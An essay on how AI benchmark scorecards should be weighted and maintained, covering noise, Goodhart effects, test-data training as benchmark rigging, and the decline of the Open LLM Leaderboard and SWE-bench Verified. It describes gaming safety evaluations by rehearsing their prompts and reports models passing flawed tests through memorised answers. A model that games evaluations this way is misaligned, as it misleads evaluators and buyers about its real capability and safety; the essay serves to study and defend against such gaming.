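The three terms are the expected score, the cost of effort and a penalty for risk. Σ is a table of the variances and covariances of the luck, and r measures how much the developer dislikes risk. The solution is a = C⁻¹·Aᵀ·v, where multiplying by C⁻¹, the inverse of C, is the matrix equivalent of division. The developer puts more effort into an activity if it raises heavily weighted items and has a low cost of effort.

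This choice leads to expected results of M·v, where M = A·C⁻¹·Aᵀ. Haupt and colleagues call M improvability. Each of its entries is the gain on one item when the weight on another, or on the same one, goes up by 1. If w lists how much society values a point on each item, the designer wants to maximise

W = wᵀ·M·v − ½·vᵀ·M·v − (r/2)·vᵀ·Σ·v

which is the value of the results minus the cost of the effort and the cost of the risk. At the best weights, a small change in v no longer raises W, so M·w − M·v − r·Σ·v = 0. Rearranging gives

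v* = (M + r·Σ)⁻¹·M·w

With a single item, each table shrinks to one number. If x is the item's improvability and s is the variance of its luck, then

v* = x·w / (x + r·s)

Suppose w = 1, x = 2 and r = 1. With a variance of 0.5, the best weight is 2/2.5 = 0.8. With a variance of 2, it falls to 0.5. If training methods then improve until x reaches 8, the best weight returns to 0.8. So the best weight on a metric can change even if society values the metric as much as before, which is an argument against fixing weights for long. If luck plays no part, or the developer doesn't mind risk, the best weights equal society's values.

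When a scorecard has several items, its designer can use a precise test in place of a noisy one. Suppose society values two items equally at 1, both have an improvability of 1, and r·s is almost zero for the first (the precise test) and 1 for the second (the noisy test). If no activity improves both items, the best weights are 1 and 0.5. If each unit of weight on one item also raises the other by 0.5, the best weights become 1.29 and 0.43. The designer relies more on the precise test because the work it encourages also improves the noisy item.

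These weights need not add up to 1, because in the model they also set how strongly the developer is rewarded overall. Haupt and colleagues extend the model to something closer to a real leaderboard, where two developers compete and the higher score wins a prize. Multiplying all the weights by the same number then changes nothing. The formula stays the same except that r is replaced by a number that depends on the size of the prize. This number is negative when the prize is so large that both developers overspend, and noisy items then get extra weight.

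The size of the noise term is uncertain even in ordinary workplaces. If the theory were right, employers would use less performance pay where results depend more on luck. *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (Prendergast, 2002) points out that empirical research has not confirmed this pattern. Whether AI developers avoid noisy benchmarks is also an empirical question.

### An audit of benchmark questions

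To apply the theory, Haupt and colleagues estimated the value, improvability and noise of questions in OLMES, a standard collection of multiple-choice tests. OLMES includes MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, and HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a text.

To measure value, they used a survey that asked 1,500 workers which tasks they would like AI to automate and where they want humans to stay involved. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, linked each question to the five most relevant of 24 work activities, such as scheduling or interpreting information. Each question then received one welfare score for automation and another for augmentation, meaning help for a human who stays involved.

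To measure improvability, they tested versions of a small, 4-billion-parameter model that had received different amounts of one kind of training. They estimated what a gain on each question would cost from the price of the training and how fast the probability of a correct answer rose. To measure noise, they compared eight training runs of an even smaller model that differed only in their random starting point.

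The questions had little to do with the work people most want AI to do. In the automation version, only 6 per cent of the links went to activities where workers welcomed both automation and augmentation. More than a quarter went to activities where they wanted little AI involvement.

Mathematics questions did badly on this measure of value. Of the 317 questions compared, 52 came from mathematics tests, and for each of them at least one general-knowledge question did at least as well on both welfare scores and better on one. Two human raters who labelled 28 questions reached the same result.

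Fine-tuning was the cheapest way to improve performance on half of the questions, reinforcement learning on 35 per cent and pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) on 14 per cent. The median cost of an improvement equivalent to raising the probability of a correct answer from 0 to 1 was $8,500 for the fine-tuning questions, $104,000 for the reinforcement learning questions and $250,000 for the pretraining questions. Haupt and colleagues infer that equal weights steer developers towards whatever fine-tuning can improve.

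HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC-Challenge were the noisiest tests. Even adjusted for difficulty, HellaSwag had about three times as much noise as MMLU. HellaSwag's wrong answers were selected to fool weak models, so models typically score the right answer only slightly above the others, and a slightly different training run can change which answer the model picks.

The audit does not compute v*, but it ranks questions separately by value, cost and noise, so a publisher could pick out those that do poorly on all three. The rankings are sensitive to the choice of judge and, as in a scorecard, to the choice of weights. When GPT-5.2 replaced Claude as the judge, the rank correlations with the original welfare scores were only 0.67 for automation and 0.50 for augmentation. When all five linked activities counted equally, instead of the most relevant counting most, the correlation for automation was only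 0.33.

The cost estimates have wide margins too. A HellaSwag question about tricks with trained dogs ranked as the 1,489th cheapest to improve, with a confidence interval from 194th to 13,373rd. The estimated cost of a 10 per cent improvement was $385, through fine-tuning on mathematics problems alone. These seem unlikely to teach a model about dogs, so the gain may come from practice in answering questions. The two sets of models are also far smaller than leading systems and come from different families. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that the value measure covers only workers and omits any effects on safety.

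### Adding gaming to the model

The formula for v* has a more basic limitation for a publisher worried about gaming, because it assumes that society values the results y themselves. A point gained by memorising answers therefore counts as much as one gained through better reasoning. A simple model, invented here for illustration, separates these two kinds of gain.

For each metric i, the developer chooses an amount of real work ai and an amount of gaming gi. Both raise the metric one for one, but only real work has any value. Real work costs ai²/2 and gaming costs gi²/(2ki), so a higher ki means that gaming is easier. The developer maximises vi·(ai + gi) minus these costs, and therefore chooses

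ai = vi and gi = ki·vi

Welfare, the value of the real work minus all costs, is then the sum over the metrics of

vi − (1 + ki)·vi²/2

Take two metrics, capability and safety, with weights that add up to 1. If neither can be gamed, equal weights are best and welfare is 0.75. Now suppose developers learn to game the safety evaluation, so that its k rises from 0 to 4.

| | Weights (capability / safety) | Real work (capability / safety) | Published score | Welfare |
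|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gaming | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Safety gameable, same weights | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| Safety gameable, best weights | 0.83 / 0.17 | 0.83 / 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.583 |
| Safety gameable, metric dropped | 1.00 / 0 | 1.00 / 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

If the publisher keeps equal weights, the published score triples, although the developer does only as much real work as before. Welfare falls by two thirds because gaming now uses 0.5 of resources. The publisher's best response is to cut safety's weight to 1/6 and raise capability's to 5/6. The score then drops from 1.50 to 0.83 while welfare more than doubles, so a falling score after a revision can be a good sign. In general, each weight should be proportional to 1/(1 + ki).

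Removing the safety evaluation is better than leaving it at half of the total weight, but worse than keeping it at a sixth, because the first units of weight produce real safety work with little gaming. Even with the best weights, though, real work on safety falls by two thirds, from 0.5 to 0.17. Someone who cares especially about safety might reject that loss and insist on a minimum weight for it.

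Ease of gaming affects the best weight here in the same way as noise does in Haupt and colleagues' formula. If the weights need not add up to 1, the best weight on a metric is 1/(1 + k), which matches their one-item formula when w and x are 1 and r·s equals k. Holmstrom and Milgrom had already noted that costly manipulation can replace measurement noise in their model and lead to exactly the same incentives. In practice, gaming and noise need different remedies. A publisher can reduce noise by adding more questions of the same kind, but a developer who has learned to game that kind of question will game the new ones too.

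An analyst who mistakes gaming for improvability can give more weight to a metric that should get less. Suppose the analyst estimates x by watching how much a metric rises when its weight goes up. In the model, x is 1 for a metric that can't be gamed. For a metric with k = 4, x appears to be 5, because each unit of weight brings 1 unit of real work and 4 of gaming. With w = 1 and r·s = 1, the one-item formula then gives the first metric a weight of 0.5 and the gameable one 0.83. The right weight for the gameable metric, allowing for both noise and gaming, is 1/(1 + 4 + 1), or 0.17. A publisher therefore needs to check the gains on new questions before giving a test more weight because models improve on it quickly.

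The invented model makes several simplifications. Work on one metric does not make work on the other easier or harder, so the model omits the competition for effort that drives Holmstrom and Milgrom's results. Real work is equally valuable on both metrics, and its value never levels off or jumps, whereas a serious safety failure might outweigh any gain in capability. Gaming wastes resources but misleads nobody, though a real buyer might rely on the inflated safety result. The publisher also knows each k exactly. The developer acts only once and takes the weights as given, but a developer who expected gaming to trigger a revision might behave differently.

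### Selecting the highest scores

Developers select on the score when they test many versions and release the one that scores highest, and so do buyers who choose among the top-scoring systems. A metric that works well on average can be unreliable for systems selected this way.

Suppose 1,000 systems have true quality spread evenly between 50 and 70. For 990 of them, the test measures quality exactly. The other ten have an average quality of 60, but they trained on the test questions and score 30 points too high. A buyer who picks at random from the top 10 per cent of scores gets an average quality of about 68. Picking from only the top 1 per cent lowers that average to 60, no better than ignoring the test, because all ten systems in that group have inflated scores.

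El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study this effect mathematically. They treat a score as the true goal plus an error and ask how well the score still correlates with the goal among the highest scores. They call Goodhart's law weak when further selection on the score stops helping the goal, and strong when it harms the goal. Most of their results assume that the error is independent of the goal. The outcome then depends on how often very large errors occur (the tail of the error's distribution).

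When errors are normally distributed (a bell curve), very large ones are so rare that an exceptional score still tends to indicate an exceptional system. The correlation between score and quality among the top scores shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly. With exponentially distributed errors, which are more often very large, and a goal that has a maximum, selection helps up to a point, after which the average quality of the selected systems stays level however high the score.

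Power-law errors, which are distributed like the sizes of cities or fortunes, have an even thicker tail and can produce the strong effect. When such an error exceeds a threshold, the expected excess is larger for higher thresholds. Suppose that quality lies between 0 and 1, that a buyer considers only systems scoring at least 10, and that the probability density of an error of size x is proportional to x^−3.5. A system of quality 0 needs an error of at least 10 to qualify, and its expected score if it qualifies is 16.7. A system of quality 1 needs an error of only 9, and its expected score if it qualifies is 16.0. Among qualifying systems, the worse ones therefore tend to score higher. As the cutoff rises further, the average quality of the selected systems falls back to that of the whole field.

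The difference between the tails is large in practice. Suppose a score has a 0.99 correlation with the goal across all systems. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rules of thumb, normal errors do little damage until selection is stricter than about one in 50 billion, but with power-law errors, selecting fewer than the top 14 per cent can be counterproductive. A developer who releases the best of 100 versions is selecting the top 1 per cent, which would require a correlation of about 0.99995 to be safe with power-law errors.

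If true quality and scoring error both have thick tails, how well the top scores reflect quality depends on which tail is thicker. When exceptionally good systems are more common than exceptionally large errors, the top scores remain an excellent guide.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose users gradually come to want whatever it shows them. The test used to choose the algorithm underestimated this effect. Across 100,000 candidate settings, the test result and the true result had a correlation of 0.8, which most evaluators would welcome. Yet the setting with the best test result had a true result of only 986, compared with 56,539 for the setting with the best true result. They present the simulation as suggestive, not as proof that deployed systems behave the same way.

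The assumption that error is independent of quality is doubtful if developers game the test, since those with weak systems may have the most to gain. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop this assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. When quality and error are both normally distributed and quality varies more than error, the correlation between score and quality still vanishes among top scores, but the average quality of the selected systems keeps rising as the score cutoff rises. They call this case benign. In this case, a publisher who saw the correlation fall among the leading systems would be wrong to conclude that the score had stopped selecting good ones.

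In their second, more troubling case, large errors have a thick tail and occur mainly where quality is low, so selection drives average quality towards its minimum. Surprisingly, quality falls faster when the tail is thinner. At a cutoff of m, average quality is proportional to 1/m² with one set of parameters and to 1/m⁴ with a thinner tail. To predict the damage, an evaluator therefore needs to know which systems have the large errors as well as how thick the tail is.

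A ceiling partly protects a score. A test marked out of 100 cannot be wrong by more than 100 points, so its errors cannot follow a power law beyond that limit. As the invented example shows, an error of 30 points is still enough to ruin the top of a table if the honest systems have similar scores. A count of users has no ceiling, and one promotion could multiply it many times.

### When averaging helps

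Combining several metrics can work as a defence, depending on how strongly their errors are correlated. Suppose four tests each correlate at 0.9 with the same goal and have equally large errors. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel in the average, which correlates at 0.97 with the goal. If the errors correlate at 0.5 with one another, the average correlates at only 0.93 with the goal, and adding more such tests would never raise that above 0.95. Errors are likely to be correlated if, for example, questions from several tests leaked into the same training data.

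Averaging also makes deliberate gaming harder, but only if each metric needs its own trick. In the invented model with k = 4, gaming a scorecard with one metric adds 4 points to the total. With ten equally weighted metrics that each need a separate trick, gaming adds only 0.4 points. If one trick raises all ten, it adds 4 points again. Such a trick might exist wherever one language model grades many of the metrics, as in the FinTrace benchmark, because an answer style that the model tends to score highly could raise all of those metrics.

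El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that averaging reduces the typical error but leaves the result as heavy-tailed as its worst component. If nine tests out of ten are accurate and the tenth is 40 points too high, the average is 4 points too high, which can easily decide first place. They suggest borrowing from robust statistics, a field that designs estimates to withstand extreme values. The simplest example is the median, which the one inflated test would hardly move. But extreme failures hardly move the median either, so a system could completely fail one safety test in ten and lose almost nothing in its overall score.

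## Fixed, published weights

Supporters of fixed weights argue that they stop the publisher from favouring anyone, keep scores comparable from year to year and let developers plan long projects. They add that simple weights often predict about as well as elaborate ones. All four arguments are weaker for AI scorecards than they first appear. A published formula also shows developers where they can gain a point with the least effort, and its metrics become outdated while the weights stay the same.

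### Protection against favouritism

In the invented scorecard, System A wins if safety's weight is below about 0.31, and System B wins if it is higher. A publisher who sets the weights after seeing the results is choosing the winner. Committing to the weights first prevents the publisher from doing this for systems that do not exist yet, even if their developers offer to pay.

Committing to fixed weights does not prevent them from being biased from the start. A publisher who wanted to help System A's developer could set safety's weight at 0.2 today and promise never to change it. The promise is worth more if the publisher justifies the weights by what users need, or lets an outsider choose them.

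Weights are also only part of the scoring rule. The Open LLM Leaderboard gave its tests equal weight, but in 2024 its publisher, Hugging Face, changed the scale. *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that the new version sets random guessing to 0 and a perfect result to 100 before averaging. Suppose one model scores 0 on a free-form test and 52 on a test with two choices per question, while another scores 10 and 40. The first model leads on raw averages, 26 to 25. Guessing alone would earn about 50 on the two-choice test, so on the new scale the 52 becomes 4 and the 40 becomes 0. The second model then leads, 5 to 2. Hugging Face acknowledges that the change can be seen as a change of weights.

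Correcting the scoring software can have a similar effect. In February 2025 Hugging Face found that its software had rejected some correct mathematics answers because of their formatting, and rescored 3,751 submissions. According to *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*, the average score on the mathematics test rose by 4.66 points, and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking.

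Both changes had good reasons, but a publisher with worse motives could use the same methods. A promise to fix the weights therefore offers little protection unless it also covers the tests, the scale and the scoring code. Hugging Face committed to more than its weights. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes how the company ran every evaluation on public code and made each model's results permanent, to discourage selective reporting.

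### Comparable scores

If the formula stays the same, readers can compare this year's totals with last year's. But comparability is a better reason to keep the same tests than to keep the same weights. A publisher who changes the weights but has stored the old results can recompute every past total in seconds and publish both versions. A new test makes comparison harder because someone has to run it on old systems, and developers may have withdrawn some of them.

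Keeping the measurement fixed also has a drawback. Hugging Face used a single version of its testing software so that every model faced the same questions under the same settings. This kept the leaderboard's scores comparable with one another. But the software's developers kept changing it, and people who used newer versions got results that no longer matched the leaderboard's.

### Long investments

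Unstable weights discourage slow, genuine work more than quick gaming. Suppose safety has a weight of 0.5, and the publisher has a 30 per cent chance of halving it each year. A developer planning a two-year safety project should expect a weight of about 0.36 when the project is finished, while one who spends a month training a model to decline the evaluation's exact prompts can expect a weight of almost 0.5.

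Uncertainty itself also burdens developers who dislike risk. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, extend Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model to an employer who chooses at random between two pay formulas, so that the worker does not know which task will pay more. They prove that for every such scheme there is a transparent one that produces the same total effort with less risk for the worker. In their model, however, the transparent scheme does badly at dividing that effort between tasks.

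A promise to keep a metric's weight fixed helps a long project only if the metric stays in use until the project is finished. The second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard lasted less than nine months, so a guaranteed weight on a named test is of little use to a developer with a two-year plan. A publisher could instead guarantee the weight of a category, such as coding or safety, and replace the tests inside it as they stop being useful. Developers could plan around the category, but they would have to trust the publisher to choose its tests fairly.

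### Simple weights and prediction

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979) compared equal weights with weights fitted by regression to predict past outcomes as closely as possible. One of his cases used test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of students' colleges to predict how professors would later rate graduate students at the University of Oregon. Predictions that weighted the standardised predictors equally had a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings, compared with 0.38 for fitted weights tested on students outside the fitting sample. Equal weights also did slightly better in two studies of students' grades, but they did worse in a study that separated neurotic from psychotic patients, with a correlation of 0.34 compared with 0.46 for fitted weights.

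Fitted weights can predict worse than equal weights because regression also fits the chance patterns in a small sample. Equal weights avoid this problem and usually lose little accuracy. The statistician Howard Wainer made this argument in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (1976). Suppose the predictors are standardised and independent, and the best weight for each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. Giving every predictor a weight of 0.5 then reduces the explained share of the outcome's variance by an average of 1/48, or about 2 percentage points, per predictor.

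These results hold only if the evaluator knows whether a higher value of each predictor is good or bad, and puts all the predictors on a common scale. If a higher value is good, it must stay good at every level of the other predictors. The choice of weights matters least when the predictors are positively correlated. If the three metrics in the invented scorecard all correlate at 0.5 with one another, a total with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 correlates at 0.96 with an equally weighted one. If the metrics are independent, the correlation between the two totals is 0.87. If the metrics correlate at −0.3, it falls to 0.70, so the publisher's choice of weights matters a great deal.

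Dawes also recommended simple weights when there is no measurable outcome. Most AI scorecards lack one, since there is no agreed measure of how much good a system has done. Even if there were, a table of ten models would be too small to estimate weights reliably by regression.

The studies leave two gaps for a publisher. First, they measured accuracy across a whole group, but buyers look mainly at the top of a ranking, where Sha and Zhao found that small changes in weights often replaced the leader. Second, the people in Dawes's data were not trying to raise a score that he had published, so his evidence supports fixed weights for prediction but provides little information about how well they resist gaming. It does suggest that if many sets of weights predict about equally well, a publisher can choose among them for their resistance to gaming and lose little accuracy.

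### Where a point is cheapest

When the formula is published, a developer can calculate the cost of raising the total score in different ways. Suppose the invented scorecard gives capability a weight of 0.3, safety 0.5 and usage 0.2, with the scale fixed at its original values. One percentage point of safety adds 0.5/4 = 0.125 to the total, and one point of capability adds 0.3/10 = 0.03. Suppose also that a real improvement costs $2 million per point in safety and $1 million per point in capability, while rehearsing the safety prompts costs $100,000 per point. Raising the total by 0.1 then costs about $3.3 million through capability, $1.6 million through real safety work and $80,000 through rehearsal.

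The publisher usually cannot make the same calculation, because it doesn't know each developer's costs. In Ederer and colleagues' model, a worker likewise knows which of two tasks is easier for them, but the employer does not. The employer wants a balance of both tasks, but a worker paid by a known linear formula puts too much effort into the easier one. They prove that no transparent linear scheme can induce both types of worker, those who find the first task easier and those who find the second easier, to do some of each task, even if the employer offers a menu of formulas to choose from.

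American law schools provide a real example. The magazine U.S. News & World Report publishes an influential ranking of them, based on a weighted sum. Ederer and colleagues give its weights in 2013 as 40 per cent for reputation, 25 for the selectivity of admissions, 20 for graduates' success in finding jobs and 15 for faculty resources. They list several ways in which schools exploited the formula:

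- Some schools cut the number of full-time students to raise the median admission test score and grades. If a class of 200 loses its 40 weakest students, the new median is the score of the student who used to rank about 80th, although nobody has learned anything.
- Some created jobs for their own graduates to raise the employment rate.
- Some heavily advertised their professors' scholarship to improve their reputation.

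By 2010, U.S. News had signalled that it would stop being "totally transparent" about its method. It has also changed its weights substantially. Above the Law's *End of an era* (2026) lists the weights for the April 2026 law school ranking, in which Yale lost first place. Employment counts for 33 per cent, bar examination results for 25 and reputation for 25. Admission scores, grades and the acceptance rate together count for only 10.

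Under the new weights, a school gains less by shrinking its class and more by employing its own graduates. According to TaxProf Blog (2026), further graduate study earns maximum credit, and so does a full-time, long-term fellowship funded by the school if the role requires a law degree or passing the bar exam. A school with 200 graduates could therefore raise its employment rate by five percentage points by funding ten fellowships. Some of these fellowships are valuable public service jobs, but the formula gives the same credit to one that exists only to raise the school's ranking.

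For this metric, U.S. News sorts graduates' outcomes into 45 job types and, as TaxProf Blog notes, does not reveal how much each one counts. But it does say which kinds of job earn full credit, so schools know enough to find an easy way to raise their scores.

### Training on tests as bribery

How easily a developer can reach first place also depends on how the publisher combines the results. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, by Gordienko, Schollmeyer, Kreuter and Jansen, treats a benchmark with many tasks as an election. Each task is a voter that ranks the models, and the rule for combining tasks is the voting system. Training a model on one task's test data is like bribing one voter, who then moves that model up the ranking and leaves the order of the others unchanged.

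Election theorists call this shift bribery. In the version used here, each voter has a fixed price however far the candidate moves up their ranking, so a briber can move the candidate to first place for the same price as a smaller rise. The researchers prove that the two problems are identical for any rule that uses only rankings and never penalises a model for rising on a task.

If the publisher ranks models by mean win rate, which is the share of rivals a model beats on each task, averaged across tasks, then finding the set of tasks that requires the least training is NP-hard. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem quickly as the number of tasks grows, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

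NP-hardness offers publishers limited protection because it concerns the worst case, and an actual leaderboard may be easy to solve. The researchers used standard optimisation software to find exact answers for thousands of models. When all tasks cost the same, a developer who accepts more tasks than necessary has an even simpler option. A fast method never needs more than one and a half times the minimum number of tasks, plus one, so if 10 tasks would be enough, it finds a set of at most 16.

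For a practical measure of resistance, the researchers therefore count the smallest number of tasks on which a developer must train to put a given model first. Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks. The developer's model scores 70 on eight of them and 20 on the other two, for an average of 60, while the leader scores 72 on every task. The number depends on the rule:

- Under the mean, the developer needs 10 × 12 = 120 more points. Training on the two weak tasks can add up to 160, so two tasks are enough.
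- Under the median, the model needs 72 or more on half of the tasks. (With an even number of tasks, the researchers use the higher of the two middle scores.) It has no such result yet, so the developer needs five tasks.
- Under mean win rate, the answer depends on the rest of the field. Suppose there are many rivals, the leader beats 90 per cent of them on each task, and the developer's model beats half of them on eight tasks and none on the other two. Its average is 40 per cent, so it needs 500 more percentage points across the ten tasks. The two weak tasks supply 200 and each of the others supplies 50, which makes eight tasks in all.

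The researchers applied this measure to two real benchmarks whose tasks all have equal weight. They used HELM results for 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, and Open LLM Leaderboard results for 4,507 models on the 24 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard (BBH). They treated each model in turn as the one a developer wants to promote, and assumed that training on a task raises the model's score on that task to 100 per cent. They also tested pairwise majority, under which the winner must do at least as well as each rival on at least half of the tasks. The table gives the median across all models.

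| Rule for combining tasks | MMLU: subjects needed, of 57 | BBH: tasks needed, of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Mean win rate is the hardest rule to rig on both benchmarks. The median helps on MMLU but not on BBH. Many BBH entries are variants from the same account, but when the researchers kept only the best model from each of 718 accounts, mean win rate still required 21 tasks and the other figures did not change.

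The rule for combining tasks can matter as much as the weights. On MMLU, switching from the mean to mean win rate nearly triples the number of subjects a typical developer must train on, even though every subject's weight stays the same. The weights still matter under the mean, because a developer facing unequal weights would start with the tasks where weight times possible gain is highest. If a single safety test has half the weight, training on that test alone may be enough.

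Most of these models are far from the top, so the medians make a leaderboard look safer from its strongest contenders than it is. If a developer trains on up to ten MMLU subjects, six of the 21 models behind the leader can take first place under the mean, but only one can under mean win rate. On BBH, training on ten tasks is enough for 19 per cent of models to take first place under the mean and 3 per cent under mean win rate.

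The researchers acknowledge that assuming perfect scores favours the developer. Leaked data often raises a score only partly, and training on it can harm performance elsewhere. But counting tasks can overstate resistance. The count is a good measure if each additional task takes more work to train on or adds to the risk of detection. If someone can collect a whole public benchmark at once, with little more work than collecting one task, no rule gives much protection.

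### The price of win rates

A model's win rate depends on which other models are in the table, so a developer can raise it by adding entries. Suppose models X, Y and Z take two tests, finishing in the order X, Z, Y on the first and Y, X, Z on the second. X wins three of its four comparisons, a mean win rate of 75 per cent, and Y wins two, or 50 per cent. Y's developer then enters two slightly weaker copies of Y, which finish just behind it on both tests. Y now wins six of its eight comparisons and X wins five, so Y leads by 75 per cent to 62.5, even though the test results of X, Y and Z have not changed.

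*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* measures resistance to training on test data. It does not measure resistance to extra entries of this kind, which can also distort arenas where users vote on models. The danger is practical on an open leaderboard, since Hugging Face reports that users sometimes submitted many variants at once. A publisher could count only one model per developer, or compute every win rate against a fixed panel of models. But a fixed panel would become outdated. Once every new system beat every panel member on every task, all the new systems would score 100 per cent.

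A small change in one result can also alter many comparisons at once. In 2025, HELM's publishers cited this sensitivity and the dependence on rivals as reasons for using mean scores in a new leaderboard, HELM Capabilities.

Under pairwise majority, extra entries cannot change the result between X and Y, because that comparison uses only their own results. Its weakness is that it can produce a cycle, in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. In each benchmark, one model beat every other, so there was no cycle at the top.

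### How the Open LLM Leaderboard aged

Tests can become uninformative even under a scoring rule that is hard to rig. Hugging Face created the Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023 after its researchers struggled to reproduce other developers' published scores, which often came without code or relied on favourable settings. The leaderboard ran every model the same way and attracted more than two million visitors in ten months.

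Hugging Face replaced all of the tests on 26 June 2024 and gave three reasons (Fourrier, *Open-LLM performances are plateauing, let’s make it steep again*, 2024). Models had reached the human baseline on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC, so those tests were saturated. Some developers had included GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions) in their fine-tuning data. Some tests also contained errors.

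One of the errors shows how a fixed weight can penalize good systems. The GSM8K software treated a colon as the end of an answer, so it cut off the answers of models that wrote longer explanations. Several models, mostly from the Chinese developer 01.AI, had scored 0 for this reason but did decently on MATH, the harder mathematics test that replaced GSM8K. Those zeros had counted at full weight the whole time. Other models had scored well on GSM8K but scored close to 0 on MATH, which may reflect contamination or the harder questions.

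The second version used six new tests. At launch, the leading model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, averaged 43 out of 100 and the next averaged 37, so the leaderboard could separate strong systems again. But it stopped accepting submissions on 13 March 2025. According to Kearns, the creators said the tests had become obsolete because they did not assess the abilities newer models were developing in reasoning and in agentic work, meaning tasks carried out over many steps. Better weights could not have solved this, since none of the six tests measured those abilities.

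The day after the closure, burtenshaw posted on Hugging Face's site, recommending a range of more specialised leaderboards and welcoming an end to reliance on one company. A user replied that the leaderboard had only needed new datasets every few months, and that independent developers could no longer compare their own models with others. Replacing the datasets regularly would have kept that service going, but scores from before and after each replacement would not have been comparable.

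### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

SWE-bench Verified aged in much the same way, although experts had checked every problem in it. OpenAI introduced the benchmark in August 2024 to measure how well models repair real software. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark, and OpenAI kept 500. A model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and hidden tests then check whether the repair works.

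*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) finds that by early 2026 the top five models on SWE-bench Verified were within 1.3 percentage points, or six or seven problems out of 500. At that level, luck in the choice of problems would typically move a score by about 1.8 points. The same five models differed by 9.1 points on a test of scientific reasoning, so a scorecard that weighted the two tests equally would have ranked them mostly by their scores on the reasoning test.

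OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores on 23 February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, which raised the question of whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the test. OpenAI chose 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers examine each. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of these problems. In 35.5 per cent, the hidden tests required details that a correct repair did not need, such as a particular function name. In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention.

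About 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems were therefore faulty, even if every problem outside the audit was sound. A model that failed all of them could score at most about 84 per cent, just above the record at the time. Scoring higher would require passing faulty tests, which is easier for a model that has seen the answers.

OpenAI also found evidence that models had been trained on some of them. It tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and for certain tasks all three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description never mentioned, and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. Developers need not have cheated, since the problems come from popular public code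 that they use for training. But a fixed weight on the benchmark would increasingly have rewarded models for exposure to that code.

Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI's judgement deserves some caution, since the company was retiring a test on which it competed with other developers. But it published examples and detailed figures, so its case is easier to check than a bare statement that the test was out of date.

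Its recommended replacement was SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI with longer and more realistic tasks, 731 of them public. In eight months, the best models' results on the public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken. Automated checks with a final human review found 200 faulty tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026 (the date given in The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*), less than five months after making it.

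### Announcing the end in advance

A publisher can keep much of the benefit of fixed weights by stating in advance when it will replace a test. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) proposes criteria for retiring a benchmark, including saturation, memorisation, a high error rate and tasks that no longer matter. A scorecard's rules could set numerical thresholds for these criteria. For example, the publisher might promise to replace a test once the top five systems differ by less than the typical sampling error, or once an independent audit finds faults in a tenth of the questions. SWE-bench Verified would have met both conditions for replacement by early 2026.

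A rule that makes the publisher retire a test once every system scores near the top limits favouritism, because the publisher cannot keep or drop tests to please particular developers. But developers can trigger the rule on purpose by all preparing for the safety test until their systems score near the top. They gain little if safety's weight then passes to a new safety test, but if the rules let the publisher spread that weight over capability and usage, their systems are no longer scored on safety.

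## Minimum weights and pass/fail thresholds for safety

A locked minimum weight would stop a publisher from handing safety's share of the score to capability and usage when a safety test wears out. The publisher promises that in every edition of the scorecard

w_safety ≥ m

where m is a number chosen in advance, such as 0.4. If the scorecard has several safety tests, the promise covers the sum of their weights. A minimum is locked only if the publisher cannot lower it alone, for instance because a contract forbids it or an independent board has to agree.

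### How a minimum weight differs from a threshold

The promise binds the publisher but doesn't limit how badly a system can score. Suppose a scorecard has two metrics, each marked out of 100, with weights of 0.6 on capability and 0.4 on safety. System C gets 95 for capability and 40 for safety, while System D gets 65 and 75. The publisher considers any safety score below 60 a failure. C still wins by 73 to 69, because its 30-point lead in capability adds 18 points to its total and its 35-point deficit in safety takes away only 14. D would win under other rules, such as one that disqualifies any system that fails on safety.

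| Rule | System C | System D | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum with 0.4 on safety | 73 | 69 | C |
| Same sum, with a pass/fail threshold of 60 on safety | Fails | 69 | D |
| Same sum, capped at 65 for systems below 60 on safety | 65 | 69 | D |
| Weighted geometric mean | 67.2 | 68.8 | D |

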